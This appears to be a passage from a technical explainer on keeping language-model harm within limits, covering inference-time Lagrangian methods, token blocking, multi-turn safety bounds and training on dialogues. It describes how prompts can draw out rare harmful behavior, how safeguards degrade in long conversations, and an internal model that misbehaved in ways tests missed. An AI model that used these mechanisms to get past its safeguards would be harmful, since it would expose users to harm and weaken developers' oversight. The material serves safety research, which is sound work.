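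Sootla and colleagues had seen a similar gap between theory and practice. Their learned policies stayed within the budget in every test run of a simple pendulum task but exceeded it in a few runs of a harder navigation task.

### Choosing among whole responses

A developer who only wants to limit the average cost *c* can also do that during generation, without changing the model's weights. LARA, a method from *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), finds the multiplier λ for a constraint on the expected cost and then scores responses by *r* − λ*c*, where *r* is the reward.

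LARA estimates λ from scored responses of the reference model, as Huang and colleagues do before fine-tuning. The average cost under the best policy falls steadily as λ rises, so a program can find the right value by repeatedly halving an interval. In the four-response example, λ = 2 gives *bb* a probability of 20% and λ = 4 gives it 3.2%. Trying λ = 3 gives 8.3%, so the right value lies between 3 and 4, and further halving leads to 3.54.

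For whole responses, this λ gives the exact solution of the constrained problem. A program can sample from that solution by drawing responses from the reference model and accepting each with a probability proportional to e^((*r* − λ*c*)/β). In the four-response example, it would always accept *ba* and accept *bb* 7.9% of the time. It would need about 2.5 draws per accepted response, and 5% of the accepted responses would be *bb*, as the limit allows.

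Chittepu and colleagues approximate this distribution with best-of-*N* selection, which returns the response with the highest *r* − λ*c*. In the example, at λ = 3.54, the best of two draws is *bb* 6.25% of the time, slightly over the limit, and the best of four is *bb* only 0.4% of the time. But in their tests with two models of about three billion parameters, the average cost crossed the limit close to the calculated λ.

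Choosing token by token is harder because a real model's exact next-token probabilities can't practically be computed. Methods instead estimate the value of each unfinished response, so Chittepu and colleagues describe LARA as a heuristic in this setting. Results depend heavily on the quality of these estimates. Methods that scored unfinished text with a reward model for complete responses did poorly, while one that trained a separate predictor for unfinished text did best among the token-level methods.

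They also prove a bound on the error in λ, but it contains exponentials that make it useless at realistic sample sizes. Even if β = 1 and rewards, costs and λ are at most 1, it would take about 24 billion responses per prompt to reduce just the part of the bound due to sampling responses to 0.01. The calibration prompts also have to resemble the prompts in use.

In the comparison with fine-tuning on Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF had the best overall balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. LARA with best-of-*N* selection was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless when scored with publicly released reward and cost models.

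When GPT-4o-mini judged the same responses, changing λ made almost no difference. Chittepu and colleagues point out that its ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness were correlated at 0.73, so it may have been rating general quality. A higher λ may also have improved the cost model's score more than it reduced actual harm.

### Why the password rule works

The password rule works because the cost is known exactly and a small state contains everything about the prefix that affects future costs. In state 5, the token "ird" completes the password whether the text so far is a poem or a tax form. The program can therefore find the safe tokens for every possible prefix by finding them for eight states.

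A budget can work the same way. Suppose a response may contain at most three web links, and the program counts each "http" as a link. It tracks how many links are left and how much of "http" it has just read, which takes 16 states, plus one for a violation. When no links are left, it blocks any token that would complete another "http". The limit then holds for every response without a search or a multiplier.

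InferenceGuard's budget summarises the costs so far, but a learned network computes the cost of the next sentence from the whole text. Two prefixes with 4 points left in the budget can therefore have different safe continuations. The program has to sample continuations and score them, and it may miss the safe ones.

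## From one response to a whole conversation

The methods described so far limit the cost of a single response and assume that the process ends there. In a conversation, the user reads the response and writes again. Constrained Markov decision processes can still describe conversations, but the solution then depends on how users behave, and the guarantee holds on average over those users.

### The two-level process

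*Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on training conversational agents, treats a conversation as a Markov decision process whose state is the full history. The model's action is a whole message, and the user's next message comes from the environment. Adding the token-level process gives two levels. While the model is writing, each token it picks joins the text with certainty, as before. When the model ends its turn, the user replies:

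$$y_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid h_t),\qquad x_{t+1}\sim U(\cdot\mid h_t\,\|\,y_t),\qquad h_{t+1}=h_t\,\|\,y_t\,\|\,x_{t+1}$$

Here *h*ₜ is the conversation up to and including the user's *t*-th message, *y*ₜ is the model's response, and *U* gives the probability of each possible user reply, where leaving counts as a reply.

Nobody knows *U*, because it depends on who the user is and what they want, which the text may not show. As with the pharmacist and the poisoner, averaging over everyone who could have taken part in the same conversation gives a *U* that depends only on the text, so the full conversation is still a Markov state. But this average depends on the population of users, which a new model can change. If people discover that the new model answers questions the old one refused, more of them will ask those questions.

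The user's turns also change the calculation of the best policy for a given multiplier. At the model's tokens, the value of a prefix is still the logarithm of an average of exponentials. At the user's turn it is a plain average:

$$V(h\,\|\,y)=\sum_{x}U(x\mid h\,\|\,y)\,V(h\,\|\,y\,\|\,x)$$

Suppose the user is equally likely to ask a follow-up question with value 3 or one with value 0. The correct value before the user asks is the average, 1.5. With β = 1, the formula for the model's own tokens would give 2.36. That would be correct only if the policy could make the better question more likely.

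### Three meanings of a safe conversation

Let a user's strategy ν be a rule that gives each next message a probability after any conversation so far. Let *S*ₖ(ν) be the chance that all of the model's first *k* responses to that user are safe. "The conversation is safe with probability at least 1 − δ" can then mean three things:

| Meaning | Requirement | How a developer could show it |
|---|---|---|
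| Average over users | The average of *S*ₖ(ν) over the population is at least 1 − δ | Sample and check real conversations |
| Fixed user | *S*ₖ(ν) is at least 1 − δ for one particular ν | Run the same strategy many times |
| Worst case over users | *S*ₖ(ν) is at least 1 − δ for every ν | Prove it for every possible message |

Suppose 999 of 1,000 users each have a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful response during their conversation, and the remaining user has a 90% chance. The average is 0.19%. With δ = 1%, the model is safe on average but not in the worst case, because the last user's chance exceeds δ.

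The constrained optimum gives only the average guarantee, and only if *U* is correct. The per-conversation constraint must hold for each whole conversation, whatever the user writes, so it is the worst-case requirement with δ = 0.

### How per-turn limits add up

Suppose each response is safe with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that 20 responses in a row are safe is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. To raise that chance to 95%, each response must be safe with probability 0.9974. At that rate, the chance that 200 responses in a row are safe is 60%.

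Real responses are not independent, and the true figure can be higher or lower. In each row of this table, the chance of a harmful response is 5% at every one of the 20 turns:

| Pattern | Harmful responses per conversation, on average | Conversations with none |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of conversations go wrong at every turn, the rest never do | 1 | 95% |
| Each turn is independent | 1 | 36% |
| Every conversation goes wrong exactly once, at a random turn | 1 | 0% |

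A limit on the expected total cost can't distinguish these patterns, because the average is one harmful response in each.

Dependence between turns could plausibly go in either direction. A refusal stays in the text and may make the model more likely to refuse again, so safe turns cluster, and harmful turns can cluster the same way. But users also choose when to stop. If a user keeps asking until the first harmful response, and each response independently has a 5% chance of being harmful, the conversation lasts 20 turns on average. Every such conversation ends with a harmful response, even though only 5% of all responses are harmful.

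Suppose each response has at least a 0.95 chance of being safe after any safe conversation, whatever the user has written. Then the chance that all 20 responses are safe is a product of 20 conditional probabilities, each at least 0.95, so 0.95^20 is a valid lower bound even without independence. But this condition is much stronger than a 5% average violation rate, since it has to hold for every safe history.

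### A budget for the whole conversation

Under the earlier limit of three web links per response, a chatbot can send 60 links over 20 responses. A limit of ten links for the whole conversation prevents this, but it allows all ten in one response, which would break the per-response limit.

The sampling program can enforce the budget by keeping its link counter running between responses. This guarantee holds for every user, because nothing the user writes adds to the count and the program can always block another link. (The user can still open a new conversation, which resets the counter unless the company tracks accounts.)

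For harm in general, the cost of a conversation may not be the sum of separate costs for its responses. For example, three answers may each be harmless alone but dangerous together. A developer can still write the total as a sum by defining each response's cost as the increase it causes. If the conversation had a cost of 2 before a response and 5 after it, that response has a cost of 3. But then the cost model has to read the whole conversation, so its errors on long texts matter too.

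### Why training rarely reaches late turns

If every training prompt is a single question, training never visits a prefix from the twentieth turn of a conversation, so a limit on average harm doesn't restrict what the model writes there.

Training on whole conversations gives limited protection against harmful responses in late turns, because most conversations are short. Suppose 70% of conversations continue after each turn. Only 0.7¹⁹, or about 0.11%, reach the twentieth turn, and responses from that turn onwards also make up 0.11% of all responses. All of these late responses could be harmful without breaking a 0.2% limit on the average rate of harmful responses.

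Old conversations are also an imperfect substitute for new ones. A developer can take a logged conversation and have the new model write the 20th response, but the first 19 came from the old model. Replaying only the user's messages doesn't solve this, since the user wrote them in reply to the old model and might have answered the new model differently.

In *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models that accept images and had already received safety training on single questions. These models still produced harmful content in conversations often enough that the researchers concluded the training doesn't carry over reliably.

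### Certified bounds over several turns

Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, try to prove a worst-case guarantee for conversations. They turn the conversation so far into a point in a space of numbers and divide that space into a safe and an unsafe region. Their *k*-turn robustness is

$$\rho_k=\inf_{\nu\in\Pi_\varepsilon}\Pr\big[\text{the conversation is in the safe region after each of the first } k \text{ turns}\big],$$

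where Π_ε is the set of user strategies that the guarantee covers. The infimum is the lowest value that any of these strategies can reach or approach.

Their basic result is the product bound. If *p* is the lowest chance of staying safe for one more turn, over all safe points and all permitted messages, then ρₖ is at least *p*ᵏ. With *p* = 0.95, the bound is 60% for ten turns, 36% for 20 and 8% for 50. It stays above 90% for only two turns.

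They also prove that *p* alone can't give a better bound. In their example, each turn is safe with probability *p* whatever the user writes and whatever happened before, so the system's robustness is exactly *p*ᵏ. A better guarantee therefore needs another property of the system, and Liu and colleagues propose two.

One assumption is that conversations fall into groups, called modes, and seldom move between them. In the paper's example, a turn within a mode is safe with probability at least 0.98, a change of mode is safe with probability at least 0.7, and there are at most three changes in 20 turns. The whole conversation is then safe with probability at least 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³, or 24%. The paper compares this with a product bound of 12%, which uses *p* = 0.9. But *p* is the minimum probability of safety over all permitted turns, including changes of mode, so it can't be 0.9 if the probability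 for a change can be as low as 0.7. With *p* = 0.7, the product bound would be below 0.1%. Modes could therefore raise the bound a great deal, provided that the user can't force more than three changes.

The other property is safety persistence. The safety margin of a conversation is its distance from the unsafe region. A system has (α, β)-safety persistence if, from every safe point, there is a probability of at least β that the next turn is safe and keeps at least a fraction 1 − α of the margin. Then ρₖ is at least βᵏ, and also at least 1 − *k*(1 − β), which is easier to work out by hand. With β = 0.98, the second bound gives a probability of at least 90% that five turns in a row are safe.

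Under Liu and colleagues' definitions, β can be at most *p*, because persistence requires the next turn to be safe and also to keep most of its margin, from every safe point and for every permitted message. They present βᵏ as an improvement whenever β is greater than *p*, which therefore can't happen. Their experiments report β = 0.79 and *p* = 0.78 for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, but they estimate β from the share of successes in a sample, which is closer to an average than to a worst case.

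The guarantee is narrowest in the user messages it permits. At each point in the conversation, the user may change only a few characters of a reference message, five in the main experiments. This covers spelling mistakes but not a different question. Liu and colleagues say the same framework could cover changes of meaning, once someone finds a way to certify a single turn against them.

The full conversation is always a Markov state, but the point that represents it may not be, because two conversations with nearly the same point can be likely to turn out differently. The same value of *p* would then have to hold for both.

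The experiments used six models from 2023 and 2024 and 150 harmful requests. For GPT-4o, the calculated bound was 55% over five turns and 32% over ten. In trials with small changes to the characters, GPT-4o stayed safe 88% of the time over five turns and 73% over ten. If blocks of five turns were independent, the ten-turn rate would be 77%. For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the same calculation gives 44%, and the observed rate was 49%. Each setting had 100 trials, so both differences could be due to chance.

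### Can a user always bring out a rare behavior?

The best policy with a KL penalty still gives harmful responses some probability. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that, under certain assumptions, a prompt exists that makes such rare behavior common. They write the model's distribution over texts as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

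$$P(s)=\alpha\,P_-(s)+(1-\alpha)\,P_+(s)$$

α is the weight of the badly behaved part before any text is given. After a text *s*, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of that part by *P*₋(*s*)/*P*₊(*s*). A text that is much more likely under the badly behaved part than under the other part can therefore give the badly behaved part most of the weight, even if α is tiny.

By the theorem, for any positive α, some prompt makes the model's next sentence almost as bad, on average, as one written by the badly behaved part. The prompt length that guarantees this grows with the logarithm of 1/α, so making the behavior a thousand times rarer adds only a fixed amount to the length.

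Wolf and colleagues extend the result to conversations under stronger assumptions. A well-behaved response becomes part of the text and shifts the weight back toward good behavior, so the amount of user text guaranteed to be enough to make the model misbehave grows with the amount the model writes. This is one way safe turns can make later turns safer.

The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the two parts remain distinguishable, so that each further sentence from the badly behaved part carries at least a fixed amount of evidence on average. The second is that the badly behaved part stays that way after every possible prompt. Any distribution can be split into two parts, but there may be no split that meets both conditions.

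The theorem requires more than a positive probability of bad behavior. Suppose a model writes a harmful sentence once in a million sentences, whatever comes before. The probability is always positive, but no prompt can raise it. The theorem doesn't apply because a badly behaved part with a fixed weight would have to produce long runs of harmful sentences, and in this model each additional harmful sentence makes a run a million times rarer. Real language models respond strongly to their prompts, so they are probably closer to the theorem's assumptions than this model. In tests with Llama 2 13B, behavior changed roughly as the theory predicts, but Wolf and colleagues had to use other models as stand-ins for the two parts because nobody can extract the real ones.

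The theorem also concerns a fixed model on its own, so it doesn't cover a system that blocks forbidden text, as the password rule does, because blocking brings the probability of that text to zero. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, found that imperfect filters reduced harmful outputs but didn't eliminate them. Wolf and colleagues mention that capping prompt length could help in theory, though a prompt shorter than the guaranteed one may exist.

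Wolf and colleagues' theorem also does not contradict the per-prompt bound for SafeDPO. The bound requires a larger penalty if some prompt makes the reference model very unlikely to respond safely, and the theorem suggests that such prompts may exist.

### Evidence from long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent but, after many messages, give an answer that goes against the safeguards. The post gives no rates, so it doesn't show how large the problem is.

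OpenAI then updated GPT-5 in October. *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update reduced responses that fell short in mental health conversations by 65% to 80%. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported OpenAI's figure of more than 95% reliability in longer, more challenging conversations. That figure isn't necessarily a rate per turn, so raising it to the power of 20 would be a mistake. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described further changes to help ChatGPT notice risk that emerges gradually.

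Developers now commonly report separate results for single questions and conversations, and one can change without the other. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its multi-turn tests to reflect changes in how people misuse models, and found that the model performed comparably to Sonnet 4.6. A score on such a test is an average over the conversations the testers chose, so it doesn't estimate the worst case or how often the model fails in ordinary use.

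OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in severe cases where the risk comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request. OpenAI cautions in the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

OpenAI had recently seen an example of this with an internal model that works on its own for very long periods. During limited use, the model behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access under monitoring.

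### Instructions that change during a conversation

Users also add rules, alter them and withdraw them as they go. Varshney and Yadav (2026), in *StateWise*, built conversations of four to eight turns in which this happens. The rules are ones that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on a certain word. They measured persistence, the share of current rules that a response follows, and relapse, the share of withdrawn or replaced rules that it still follows. (The relapse measure leaves out rules that responses often satisfy by chance.)

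Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed 89% of the current rules at the first turn and 65% at the eighth. Conversation length may not be the only cause of the drop, since later turns can have more rules in force and only the longest conversations reach an eighth turn. Across all turns, persistence was 79% and relapse was 11%, but only 27.5% of the conversations had no errors.

In these failures, the state contains the whole conversation, including every rule and every withdrawal, but the policy doesn't use that information correctly. Failures caused by compaction are different because the summary drops an instruction.

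Asking the model to write down the current rules before answering lowered persistence to 59%, and the list was exactly right only 0.3% of the time. Varshney and Yadav then trained the model to keep such a list, first on correct examples and then on its own outputs that passed an automatic check. On new conversations with familiar kinds of rules, the list was now right at 92% of turns. But relapse rose from 11% to 26%, and the model could still follow a rule after recording that it no longer applied.

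The final stage used DPO. In most training pairs, the rejected response followed a withdrawn rule and the preferred one passed every check. This stage reduced relapse to 4%. On a harder test that included unfamiliar kinds of rules, relapse was 13% for the original model, 25% before the final stage and 9% after it.

For comparison, Varshney and Yadav gave the original model a perfect list of the rules at every turn. Relapse on the harder test was 15% when the list contained only the current rules, and 38% when it also included the withdrawn rules under a heading with an instruction not to follow them. An accurate record of the state can therefore make behavior worse, depending on how the model processes it.

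The tests covered rules about format rather than harm, in models with seven or eight billion parameters, so the rates don't carry over to safety rules in larger models. But the result is relevant to proposals to protect safety rules by repeating them in the text, because it shows that a developer has to test separately whether the model obeys the rules.

### Training on whole dialogues

Zhu and colleagues also trained models on conversations. They start from a constrained problem,

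$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\,r^{\text{help}}_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}r^{\text{safe}}_t\Big]\ge\tau,$$

where *T* is the number of turns, another model scores each response for helpfulness and safety, *w*ₜ is the weight of turn *t* and τ is the required safety score. This limit averages over the turns of each conversation as well as over conversations. If scores run from 0 to 1 and τ is 0.9, nine perfectly safe responses and one completely unsafe one are enough to meet it.

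In practice, training doesn't enforce even this limit. Zhu and colleagues replace the problem with a single reward, each turn's safety score plus 0.1 times its helpfulness score. This reward has no τ and no multiplier that rises when safety is too low.

The weight of each turn depends on how much the safety score varies across eight sampled responses. A turn at which the model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies gets more weight, because training can still change the outcome there. Zhu and colleagues say the formula also deals with turns at which the model is always unsafe, but if all eight responses are equally unsafe, the variance is zero. The formula multiplies the variance by another factor, so the product is also zero and the turn gets the lowest possible weight.

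The method improved both models tested, each with about seven billion parameters. The success rate of attempts to get harmful content fell by more than 10%, while harmlessness scores rose by at least 8% and helpfulness scores by at least 13%. The training dialogues averaged four turns, so the results give little evidence of how well the method works by the twentieth turn.

Another approach leaves the chatbot unchanged and adds a second model that reads the conversation. Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues*, had people label every turn of 2,177 dialogues for harmful intent and severity, and trained a small moderator on the labels. When the moderator detects harmful intent, it adds a warning to the user's message, and the chatbot then responds to the message with the warning attached. Across three kinds of multi-turn test, the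 average success rate of attacks on GPT-4.1 fell from 83% to 41%, though it was still 90% on one of the three. The moderator also reduced GPT-4.1's score on a general knowledge test from 91.3% to 87.2%.

None of these methods gives a bound on harm in conversations. A developer could get one for simulated users, whose *U* is known, by training the model against them and then testing it on many fresh simulated conversations. To extend the bound to real users, the developer would have to know how much they differ from the simulated ones.

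Suppose the total variation distance between a simulated user's next message and a real user's is at most 0.02 after every possible conversation history. Over 20 user messages, the distance between whole conversations can grow to 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 0.33. If at most 5% of simulated conversations contain a harmful response, we can then guarantee only that at most 38% of real ones do. The 0.02 bound would also be hard to verify, because it has to hold after every history and most long histories occur only once.
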